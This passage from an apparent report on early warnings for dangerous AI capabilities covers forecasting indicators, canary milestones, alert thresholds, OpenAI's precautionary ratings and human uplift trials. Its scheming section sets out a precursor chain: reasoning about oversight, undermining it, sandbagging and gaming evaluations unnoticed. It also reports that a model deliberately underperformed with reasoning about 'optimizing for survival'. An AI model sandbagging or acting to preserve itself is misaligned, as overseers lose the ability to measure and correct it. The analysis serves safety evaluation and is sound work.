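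Cotra, who works at METR, has proposed measures that come closer than benchmarks to separating rival forecasts. Mogensen and Stockton, in *Beyond benchmarks*, summarise an interview in which she asks what fraction of changes to a company's code AI both mostly writes and mostly reviews. People who consider human review the bottleneck should expect this figure to stay low, even when AI writes nearly all the code. It therefore separates the two sides better than the share of AI-written code does, although a company in a hurry could raise it by reviewing carelessly. Cotra also wants to know how much high-level decision-making authority companies give AI in practice, which bears directly on the forecast that people will keep control of the hardest tasks.

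She also proposes that companies run randomised trials when they introduce AI tools to their own staff. Some of the evidence that each side fits into its own view is poor. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced software developers were 19% slower with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. A later METR trial suggested a speed-up but had methodological problems. A larger trial could at least establish whether the tools speed up work.

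Cotra proposes that each company publish its best internal benchmark score at fixed intervals, for example every three months. Companies now announce scores when they release a model, so an outsider cannot tell whether a long gap between announcements means that progress has slowed or that a company is holding a model back. With regular reporting, a period without improvement would be evidence of a slowdown.

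The strength of that evidence depends on how precise the forecasts are. Suppose a forecaster is certain that a surge in AI research will begin between 2027 and 2035 and considers every year equally likely. An observer thinks this forecast and a forecast of no surge are equally likely to be right. If no surge begins in 2027, the observer's confidence in the first forecast falls only to 47%, and after three years without one it falls to 40%. If the forecaster had instead named only 2027 and 2028, as equally likely, one year without a surge would have reduced the observer's confidence to 33%.

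CSET's pessimism is well founded for anyone hoping to rule out an intelligence explosion soon, because each year without one is only weak evidence against a forecast that spans a wide range of dates. An explosion would be easier to recognise once it was under way, but perhaps too late. CSET expects few data on the hardest research tasks, such as setting strategy, until shortly before full automation. To partly address this, it suggests measuring how quickly AI moves from engineering to running experiments and then to proposing them. If each step took half as long as the one before, that would be some evidence against a plateau while humans still set strategy.

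Cotra sees particular promise in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, FRI's regular survey of 100 to 200 AI experts, economists and superforecasters. It asks for detailed predictions about the next six months, year and five years, such as whether companies will report slower hiring because of AI. Participants explain the worldview behind their predictions, and anyone can later check who was right.

Some records of this kind already exist. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment by Steinhardt in which AI experts and superforecasters predicted benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. Both groups underestimated progress. By the second year, the AI experts had improved, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. This is a reason to give less weight to superforecasters' short-term AI forecasts, but it is weaker evidence about who is right about extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues note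 that in FRI's 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about near-term AI developments and still disagreed about whether AI would kill everyone.

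## How much lead time costs in false alarms

An indicator that helps decide between rival forecasts is most useful when it does so early, but an early reading is usually weaker evidence because more can happen before the outcome.

Suppose developers reach a dangerous capability in four steps, four months apart, and after each step they have a 60% chance of taking the next one on schedule. Someone who sees the first step has 12 months' notice, but the chance that the capability arrives on schedule is only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. At the second step, the notice is eight months and the chance is 36%. At the third, the notice is four months and the chance is 60%.

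Each point where development could stall or change direction makes the outcome less certain. If an indicator came three steps before the outcome, and each step had a 95% chance of leading to the next, the outcome would be 86% likely. An alarm would also count as false if the forecaster had allowed 12 months and the outcome arrived in month 14.

### Warning of earlier milestones

One way to gain time is to watch for milestones on the way to the outcome. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, call these milestones *canaries*, after the birds that miners used to detect bad air. Researchers ask experts which milestones lead to an event. They try to ask each expert only about familiar topics, for example by asking machine learning researchers about the limits of the methods they use every day. The experts then draw a *causal graph*, in which an arrow from A to B means that progress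 on A allows further progress on B. Finally, they look for milestones with many outgoing arrows, and for bottlenecks that block an important later milestone.

Cremer and Whittlestone tried this on human-level AI. They took interviews in which 25 experts had named the main limitations of machine learning, and turned each limitation into a milestone. Their graph pointed to three canaries:

- representations that separate the features of an input so that a system can recombine them
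- a flexible memory
- the ability to use concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention

They drew the arrows themselves, so these canaries illustrate the method rather than represent an expert group's judgement. None of them comes with a test, and two experts could easily disagree about whether today's language models have a flexible memory.

A milestone that leads to many other capabilities is also a less specific warning. If a flexible memory unlocks ten capabilities and only one is dangerous, its arrival is about as good a sign of each of the nine harmless ones as of the dangerous one. Cremer and Whittlestone favour a low bar for calling something a canary, because they would rather spend slightly too much on monitoring false canaries than miss a major change. A low bar is sensible when the response is more monitoring or a public debate, but it would be harder to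 defend if each canary delayed a product.

The canary method assumes some delay between milestones. Reaching one canary milestone could lead to very rapid progress on the next ones, leaving little time to prepare. A good map of the milestones might even help researchers make that progress sooner.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, starts from the danger and works backwards to the precursory capabilities that a model would need first. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, compare them to the skills of a burglar, who cannot open a vault without locksmithing skills, and cannot learn locksmithing without being able to hold the tools. Their worked example is *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. In shortened form, the chain is:

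1. The model can reason about itself and about the existence of oversight.
2. It can reason about others having power over it, and about pursuing its goals covertly.
3. It can reason about the need to undermine that oversight.
4. It can achieve goals covertly and lie about its capabilities, which is known as *sandbagging*.
5. It can do this under strong oversight.
6. It can game evaluations without anyone noticing.

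Because a model needs every earlier skill to reach the end, a perfect test for any step would have a sensitivity of 1. The tests would differ in how many false alarms they produce. Suppose 10% of models will lead to a successor at step six within a year. Of the other 90%, suppose nine in ten can reason about oversight (step one), but only one in twenty can deceive people under strong oversight (step five). Detecting step one in a model would raise the probability that it leads to such a successor from 10% to 11%, while detecting step five would raise it to 69%.

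The fourth step also makes the later ones harder to measure, since a model that can lie about its capabilities can fail tests on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo found the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases its reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Apollo also found low overall rates of covert deception, so even this fairly late precursor is far from proof that the model schemes.

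In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus*, Pistillo considers the objection that capabilities emerge too fast and are too poorly understood for anyone to list their precursors accurately. An international standard usually takes about three years to write. METR's time horizon grew about 200-fold in the three years after GPT-4's release, so a standard written at that pace could describe models that nobody uses any more. In response, Pistillo proposes starting with the precursors that experts already agree on and letting the Frontier Model Forum build a first consensus.

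Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes that developers tell government AI safety institutes about a precursor as soon as they find it, before release, and that the institutes alert each other. This response suits an uncertain signal because a false alarm wastes little more than the time spent sharing and protecting the information.

### Setting the warning level below the danger

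The other way to gain time is to keep measuring the same capability and leave a buffer below the dangerous level, as Google DeepMind does with its alert threshold. The size of the buffer sets the lead time:

lead time = buffer ÷ rate of progress

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 and testers raise the alarm at 64. If scores rise by 2 points a month, the 16-point buffer gives eight months of lead time. If the rate doubles to 4 points a month, the buffer gives four months.

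Four months is about 17 weeks, well short of the 30 weeks of delays in the earlier example. Restoring the eight months would require lowering the warning level to 48, and many more harmless models would then set off the alarm.

The formula assumes a steady rate, but real scores can jump. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that OpenAI's results on capture-the-flag challenges (hacking puzzles with a hidden answer) rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. At that rate, about 16 points a month, the 16-point buffer would last one month. An eight-month buffer would need about 130 points, which is more than the test's maximum of 100.

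In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex only matched its predecessor on OpenAI's professional-level challenges, although it was much better at attacking simulated networks. A forecaster who relied on the challenges would have expected very little notice in November and seen no approaching danger in February, when OpenAI declared its first High rating in cybersecurity. The buffer therefore has to cover the largest plausible jump between two models, and testers have to check that the score still rises when the capability they care about improves.

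### Three warning levels compared

The table uses invented figures to compare three warning levels for the same outcome. Before any alarm, the chance that the outcome is coming is 10%, or 100 in 1,000 such situations.

| | Early level | Middle level | Late level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 12 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
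| True alarms per 1,000 situations | 95 | 80 | 60 |
| False alarms per 1,000 situations | 360 | 180 | 45 |
| Chance that the outcome is coming, given an alarm | 21% | 31% | 57% |

Sensitivity falls at the later levels because a new model may jump past the warning level before anyone tests it, or become dangerous by a route the test does not cover.

Each extra four months of lead time adds more false alarms than the last. Moving from the late level to the middle one catches 20 more real cases and adds 135 false alarms, or about 7 for each extra case. Moving from the middle level to the early one catches 15 more and adds 180 false alarms, or 12 for each. The earlier level also gives more notice of the cases that the later level would have caught anyway, which may be its main benefit.

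Acting on an alarm is worthwhile if the probability of the outcome, multiplied by the loss that acting would prevent, is greater than the cost of acting. A precaution has to prevent a loss about five times its cost if that probability is 21%, as with the early alarm, and about 1.8 times its cost if it is 57%. The early alarm would therefore justify spending about $2 billion on a precaution that would entirely prevent a $10 billion catastrophe. The justified amount is smaller in practice because a dangerous model might exist without anyone using it to cause a catastrophe.

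A company that prepares in advance can wait for the late level, whose alarms are the most reliable. Without preparation, the company needs 30 weeks to respond, and those alarms come 13 weeks too late. If it has already made its decisions and built its safeguards, it needs only 6 weeks, so the alarms leave 11 weeks to spare. But it has to pay for the preparation in all 1,000 situations, including the 900 in which the outcome is not coming.

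### OpenAI's precautionary ratings

OpenAI has applied the High level of its Preparedness Framework as a precaution in two areas. The first was biology, in July 2025, for ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks. In biology, a model at the High level could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could do this, and its test results were mixed. But it judged that earlier models were already close to the threshold, and that a series of increases could cross it even if each looked minor.

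This reasoning guards against comparing each model only with the one before it. Suppose the threshold is 80, one model scores 74, and each of the next four scores 2 points higher than the one before. A company that asks only whether each model is much more dangerous than its predecessor will answer no four times, although the last of the four scores 82.

In November 2025, OpenAI publicly rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High in cybersecurity but said it expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future". It rated GPT-5.3-Codex High about three months later. A High rating requires a model to remove existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of vulnerabilities that matter in real attacks.

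OpenAI's procedure resembles the canary method. OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced ways into a system, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. It linked each skill to a test with a "canary threshold". A model had to pass all three tests to count as possibly High, but OpenAI considered passing them "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, and OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out High capability.

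Several details of the testing make missed capabilities less likely but false alarms more likely. In the simulated networks, a model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios, up from 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. On biology questions, OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it judges whether a model has reached a threshold, so that a cautious model does not look incapable. This rule can change a score considerably, since GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer to 30% of the questions in one set.

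One of the cyber results was also close. On CVE-Bench, a test of breaking into web applications that OpenAI used to measure consistency, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three runs in 102, which chance could easily produce. OpenAI had found GPT-5.2-Codex too inconsistent for a High rating. If that judgement rested mainly on this test, chance could have affected which model set off the alarm, although GPT-5.3-Codex improved more clearly in the simulated networks.

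Outside testing was less alarming. Irregular, a security company, found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved 86% of its network attack challenges, up from 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex. It did slightly worse than GPT-5.2-Codex at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, scoring 72% compared with 75%. It solved none of the challenges in Irregular's most realistic suite, which requires a model to plan and carry out an attack in several stages. These results suggest that GPT-5.3-Codex may not have met the definition of High.

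According to its *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level on 1 September 2026, less than a month after announcing that it could not rule out that level for Astra. This was almost seven months after the High rating.

### What the early ratings bought and cost

The biology rating activated safeguards that OpenAI had already prepared, drawing on more than a year of work. One automated system screened all ChatGPT Agent traffic for biology, and a second, slower one checked whether each flagged answer was safe to show. OpenAI also banned users who tried to make biological threats and invited selected researchers to look for jailbreaks. Fortune (2025) quotes a staff member who thought releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

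*Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. But a critic points out in *ChatGPT Agent* that OpenAI did not say whether it had put in place the security controls its framework requires for High models. The model's card mentions additional controls against theft but does not make clear whether they meet that requirement. These controls matter because monitoring conversations does nothing to stop misuse of a stolen copy of the model.

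OpenAI's precautions also restricted legitimate researchers. It trained ChatGPT Agent never to give detailed practical help on dual-use topics, which are areas of research that could serve either beneficial or harmful purposes. In biology, these include some work on vaccines and medicines. OpenAI was building a programme to give vetted customers a less restricted version, but everyone else lost this help whether or not the model was dangerous.

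The cyber rating led to fewer restrictions. Users who logged in kept the advanced capabilities by default, and only those who often used the riskiest functions had to verify their identity. OpenAI sent some high-risk requests to a weaker model and could withdraw access from people who tried to cause harm. It also offered trusted defenders wider access and gave some open-source projects a free security tool. A false alarm with these consequences does much less harm than one that keeps a model off the market, so a low warning level is easier to justify.

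The February rating came on the day GPT-5.3-Codex was released, so it gave no advance notice about that model. The early warning for that model was the November forecast. The February rating did give OpenAI nearly 30 weeks to run the safeguards on real traffic before it rated a model Critical. That is far less than the two years or more that Clymer and colleagues estimate most safety practices need, so the notice was useful mainly for improving existing safeguards.

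### When a precautionary rating is a false alarm

A claim that nobody can rule out a risk is hard to disprove, because it is true whenever the tests are too weak to settle the question. A company with poor tests could make that claim for years. People need to know what a precautionary rating predicted before they can decide whether it was a false alarm.

If OpenAI's claim was about GPT-5.3-Codex, the rating was a false alarm unless that model could do what the High definition describes. Testers could still find out by running harder tests on it, provided OpenAI keeps it available. If the claim was that OpenAI's models were about to reach High, the capability of later models matters more. A model at Critical must already have passed High, so if Astra's Critical rating is accurate, the February rating was at most seven months early. But this argument fails if the Critical rating was also only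 a precaution, because neither rating would then show that a model had reached High.

The biology rating is harder to judge. OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same rating in August 2025, again without definitive evidence, and later gave it to GPT-5.3-Codex. These repeated ratings do not independently confirm the first. Testing the rating requires evidence about what novices can do with a model's help.

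If no attack occurred, that would not show that either rating was false, since safeguards may have prevented one and few people attempt such attacks. Suppose an observer thinks a model has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous model would have only a 5% chance of leading to a visible attack within a year. A year without an attack would lower the observer's estimate that the model is dangerous to about 49%.

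Companies could make their ratings easier to judge by attaching a probability and a date, such as a 30% chance that this model meets the definition and an 80% chance that some model will within a year. A single false alarm would then not mean the company had made a mistake. At the middle warning level in the table, about seven alarms in ten are false even though the test works as intended. If every precautionary rating over many years turned out to be right, the company's warning levels would probably be triggering too late.

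## Automated tests against studies with people

An automated test measures only what a model can do alone, so evidence about what novices can do with the model's help has to come from uplift studies. In both biology and software, uplift studies have produced results that there was little reason to expect from the automated tests.

### OpenAI's trial of 2024

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an uplift study meant as a possible "tripwire", a signal that caution and further testing are needed. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 student-level participants. Half of each group, chosen at random, had GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half had only the internet. The biologists with GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Participants answered questions about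 the stages of creating a biological threat, and outside experts scored the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model.

GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, but OpenAI had used a stricter threshold than usual because it was making many comparisons. If it had compared only total accuracy, the difference would have been significant. Whether the result triggered the tripwire therefore depended partly on the choice of significance threshold.

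OpenAI itself questioned the usual 5% significance threshold, which fixes the false-alarm rate and lets sensitivity depend on the number of participants and the size of the effect. The threshold is a sensible way to keep false discoveries out of scientific journals, but in a warning about dangerous models, a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm. With 100 participants, OpenAI could have detected only very large effects.

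OpenAI had several reasons not to recruit more people. It had to pay participants, run criminal background checks on them and supervise their sessions, which typically took about three hours each. Repeating the study would also teach a new group of people something about biological threats, so OpenAI deliberately kept the number of participants low. Running a question set on another model avoids these problems.

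The trial tested only whether people could find and write down information. Dangerous information was easier to find online than OpenAI had expected, yet biological terrorism has historically been rare. OpenAI suggested that the bottleneck was more likely to be laboratory access and practical expertise, which the trial's written questions could not measure.

### Tests on which models outscore experts

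Automated tests have since moved closer to practical work. In the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, models troubleshoot laboratory problems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions within the experts' own specialties. Most of the expense of such a test is in writing the questions rather than running it.

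Zhang and colleagues tested how much novices benefit from this ability. They gave eight sets of difficult biology tasks, including the virology test, to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some could use several of the leading models of mid-2025, and others had only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat the experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which may have favoured the novices.

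The models alone often did better than the novices using them. OpenAI designed its 2024 trial expecting the opposite, that a person who could rephrase questions and correct mistakes would get more out of a model than an automated test would. If novices use only part of a model's ability, an automated score overstates what they can do with it today. That gap could close without any new model, as people learn to use existing ones better.

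All of this work took place on a computer, so it left out the laboratory skills that novices may lack.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025.

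Participants attempted five standard laboratory tasks that together served as a proxy for producing a virus. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI models. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

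Hong and colleagues decided in advance to judge the trial by how many people completed a set of three tasks, which they called the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The other results were more favourable to AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier. When the researchers divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

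Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the combined results of the five tasks. It estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore plausibly reduce the chance of success by about a quarter, more than double it, or have any effect in between. The model gave an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than one they had planned.

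### How much the null result shows

The trial provides some evidence against a very large effect but little against a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. Subject experts and superforecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Completion rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

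These figures are sensitivities, so they allow a rough calculation. If the false-alarm rate was 5%, a result that falls short of significance is 0.64/0.95, or about 0.67, times as probable if AI doubles the odds as it is if AI has no effect. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely should move from 50% to only 40% confidence in a doubling. For a tripling, the likelihood ratio is 0.27/0.95, or about 0.28, and confidence should fall from 50% to 22%. (The actual result was slightly more informative than this, because the AI group did a little worse than the other group.)

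Even a small increase could matter when the outcome is catastrophic. For the core sequence, the estimated ratio from the statistical model was 1.32. Applied to the internet group's 6.6% success rate, that would be about two more successes for every 100 novices who tried. AI might also encourage more people to try, but the trial could not measure this because the researchers paid people to attend.

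Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or join the separate tasks into one project. Better software around the models, or more practice with them, might have produced larger gains. A trained biologist might also benefit in ways that a novice cannot.

The result is also weak evidence of what a novice could do with the models of late 2026, because the participants used older ones. They began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and got access to GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35.

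The laboratory study shows that a model can score high on a knowledge test and still provide only a modest benefit in the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues used models of about the same generation but found a fourfold gain in accuracy on written and computer-based tasks. The two studies measured different things, so the ratio of their gains isn't meaningful, but a difference between models is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

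Hong and colleagues suggest that experts notice when a model is wrong and know what to ask next, while novices often do not. In one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and the AI group requested correct ones at about the same rate as the internet group. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone do lab work teaches more than reading about it. During the trial, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped.

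### Developers who felt faster

People can also misjudge how much AI is helping them while they use it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the METR trial mentioned earlier, in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they already worked on. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. The developers had defined each task beforehand, so AI could not improve the result by splitting one job into several or by producing more code for the same job.

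The developers predicted that AI would reduce the time their tasks took by 24%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterward the developers still believed that it had reduced the time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning made larger errors, predicting reductions of 39% and 38%, respectively.

The estimate of the slowdown was uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%, and the setting was unusual. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict quality standards. A newcomer to a small project might have gained a lot from the same tools. The gap between how fast the developers felt they worked and their measured speed is therefore the more useful finding for anyone designing indicators, and it is a reason to discount staff surveys such as Anthropic's.

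The result also illustrates a problem with the word "uplift", which implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids using it as a main label for this reason.

The trial took less effort than the one in biology. The researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings, which covered 29% of the developers' working time, so the developers worked about 490 hours in total. At $150 an hour, their pay came to roughly $74,000. In the biology trial, Hong and colleagues' participants attended 37 sessions on average, about 22,600 hours in total, and they also needed a laboratory.

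### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but considers its data only very weak evidence of the size of the change.

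The main problem was that people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some developers refused to take part for that reason, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part withheld tasks they did not want to do without it. Others did not finish tasks for which METR had forbidden AI, and one completed none of them. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI, and that AI would cut the time by 5% on six of them and by 50% on the other four. Across all ten tasks, AI would save 2.3 of the 10 hours, or 23%. If the developer withholds the four tasks on which AI would help most, the trial measures a saving of only 5%.

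An independent analysis gives some support to this explanation. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speed-up of 6% across all the tasks and 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the withheld tasks were like those in the 12% group, including them would have raised the average speed-up.

Working time has also become harder to measure. Developers can start an AI agent on one task and work on another while it runs, so they struggle to say how long either took. METR is considering other designs, including short, well-paid trials in which people are more likely to follow the rules. It could also assign each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole study, which would stop them choosing which tasks to submit but make recruiting even harder. METR has also explored estimating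 time savings from coding agents' transcripts, which needs no comparison group but depends on a guess about how long the work would have taken without AI.

Studies in biology face a similar problem. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that search engines now include AI answers and that people in the comparison group may use AI after hours. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the participants' devices and network, but 4 of the 76 people in the internet group still reported occasionally using AI for help with the study.

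An uplift study becomes harder to run as AI becomes more useful and more widespread, which is when a warning matters most. Researchers also have to decide what "without AI" means. If they compare each new model with whatever people already use, each gain could look small even as the total gain since 2023 became very large. A fixed comparison, such as the internet as it was in 2023, would avoid this but become more artificial every year.

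### Screening with a cheap test first

Since no developer can run an eight-week trial on every model, many would use automated tests to decide which models need one. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are behind the most advanced ones. A developer first runs public benchmarks of general ability and of skills related to weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. For each benchmark, it sets a warning score well below the level of human experts. METR leaves these scores blank but gives reference values. On one set of questions about laboratory protocols, for example, human experts scored 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1% and GPT-4o 57.4%.

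If a model reaches any of the warning scores, or if the developer has specially trained it on biological data, the developer must run more intensive tests. For chemical and biological weapons, these can include asking technically trained non-experts to perform safe tasks that require similar skills, with and without the model. The developer repeats the intensive tests when it trains a model with at least four times as much effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods. It also repeats them at least every six months, because better tools and techniques can make an existing model more capable.

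METR calls the benchmarks only an "approximate proxy" for dangerous capability, but they can still work as a screen if dangerous models rarely fall below the warning scores. Suppose a regulator has to check 20 models, 2 of them dangerous, with a screen that has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.5. On average, 1.9 of the dangerous models and 9 of the 18 harmless ones go on to a full study, or about 11 in total. If each study costs $2 million, the regulator saves about $18 million compared with studying all 20.

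Suppose also that a full study has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, and that its errors are unrelated to the screen's. The regulator could then expect these results on average.

| Procedure | Full studies | Dangerous models flagged, of 2 | Harmless models flagged, of 18 | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap screen only | 0 | 1.9 | 9 | 17% |
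| Full study of every model | 20 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 67% |
| Screen, then full study | 10.9 | 1.7 | 0.45 | 79% |

Screening first reduces sensitivity very little and halves the number of false alarms. Each model that the screen clears has only a 1.1% chance of being dangerous. But the benefit depends on a good study at the second stage. If the study's sensitivity were only 0.36, as Hong and colleagues estimate theirs was for a doubling of the odds, the two stages together would flag, on average, only about 0.7 of the 2 dangerous models.

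The benefit also disappears once every model passes the screen, as with Karnofsky's easy tests. Leading companies' models already outscore most virologists, so these companies would need a harder screen or one study that covers several similar models.

A large Amazon study shows that preliminary warning signals can fire without a confirmed danger behind them. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 527 non-experts to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without access to an unreleased model. A simple automated check for instructional and technical words in the participants' conversations with the model exceeded its 70% warning level in all four areas, with rates of 96% to 98%. Expert graders also rated enough of the instructions as expert-level to exceed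 the criterion for that measure in all four areas.

Only the radiological area met the test for a material gain from the model. The test required a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of the marking scale, both when people wrote a plan from scratch with the model and when they used it to revise an earlier plan. In the chemical area, the model improved some non-scientific parts of existing plans, but this did not satisfy the rule. Such a demanding rule produces few false alarms but may miss real dangers, which is the opposite of the balance OpenAI recommended in 2024. Amazon then trained the model further, strengthened its filters and retested it, and it no longer exceeded the criteria.

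Amazon's study took a lot of work even though nobody carried out a plan. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people, checked over 2,000 who registered, and collected roughly 700 plans. Each plan received four to six expert evaluations, for a total of at least 2,800. Gupta and colleagues say this workload limits larger studies and suggest that AI could mark the plans first and people could check the results.

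### When the study outlasts the model

An uplift study may end after the model it tests is obsolete. Hong and colleagues published their findings 34 weeks after the first session, although the laboratory work took only eight weeks. At METR's estimated doubling time of 131 days, the time horizon of the best models would have grown about 3.5-fold in those 34 weeks.

In the earlier example with a lead time of 36 weeks, a study at this pace would leave a margin of minus 22 weeks. The sessions would take 8 weeks, publication another 26 weeks after the last session, the decision 8 weeks and building safeguards 16 weeks, for a total of 58 weeks. If the researchers reported privately to officials within 4 weeks of the last session, the margin would be zero. Recruiting participants would add time in either case.

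The objection is strongest when a study finds no effect. A null result applies only to the models tested and to people with the participants' level of skill, so it becomes less relevant with each new model. A finding of large uplift stays relevant longer, because later models can usually do at least as much as earlier ones. A company that found large uplift would have good reason to protect its next model without waiting for another trial, unless it had removed the dangerous ability, as Amazon tried to do.

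Smaller studies could finish sooner. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a randomised study in which five people tried to reproduce the results of 20 scientific papers, with and without AI agents. AI saved time and helped people get past obstacles, but five people are too few to show whether the same would hold in other fields. The participants also knew when they had AI, which could have affected how they worked. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a small pilot, argues that such studies cannot rely on the usual standards of statistical significance and should combine measured results with observations of how people worked. This is reasonable when the alternative is no evidence, but it gives a company more room to interpret an ambiguous result in its own favour.

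*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes that AI safety institutes coordinate the infrastructure for routine, standardised uplift studies. A permanent programme could keep laboratories, approved procedures and a pool of volunteers ready, which would remove much of the delay before each trial. If it used the same tasks every year, testers could also learn how changes in benchmark scores relate to changes in what novices achieve, and then interpret a new model's score within days.

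Measuring how models' effect on people's success changes from year to year would need larger trials than anyone has run in a laboratory so far. Suppose one year's models made success 1.4 times as likely and the next year's made it twice as likely. With an interval as wide as the one Hong and colleagues reported, researchers could not tell the two results apart. Halving its width would take about four times as many people, or roughly 600 participants and 90,000 hours of their time.

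Until such a programme exists, developers have to act on automated tests before a study with people can confirm the danger, as OpenAI did with its precautionary biology ratings. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* rejects waiting for a biological threat event before deciding how strong safeguards should be. A study that ends after the model is obsolete can still inform later decisions by showing whether the score that prompted the precaution was set too low.

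## How Anthropic's acceleration threshold worked in 2026

Anthropic has a warning threshold that needs no trial with human participants, because it concerns the pace of AI progress itself. Its Responsible Scaling Policy treats a "dramatic acceleration" of AI development as an early warning, and the company reaches the threshold if it makes two years of past progress in one. The quantity to watch is

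acceleration = present rate of progress ÷ past rate of progress

and the warning value is 2. Anthropic measures progress with the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. If AECI scores used to rise by 15 points a year, the company crosses the line when they rise by 30.

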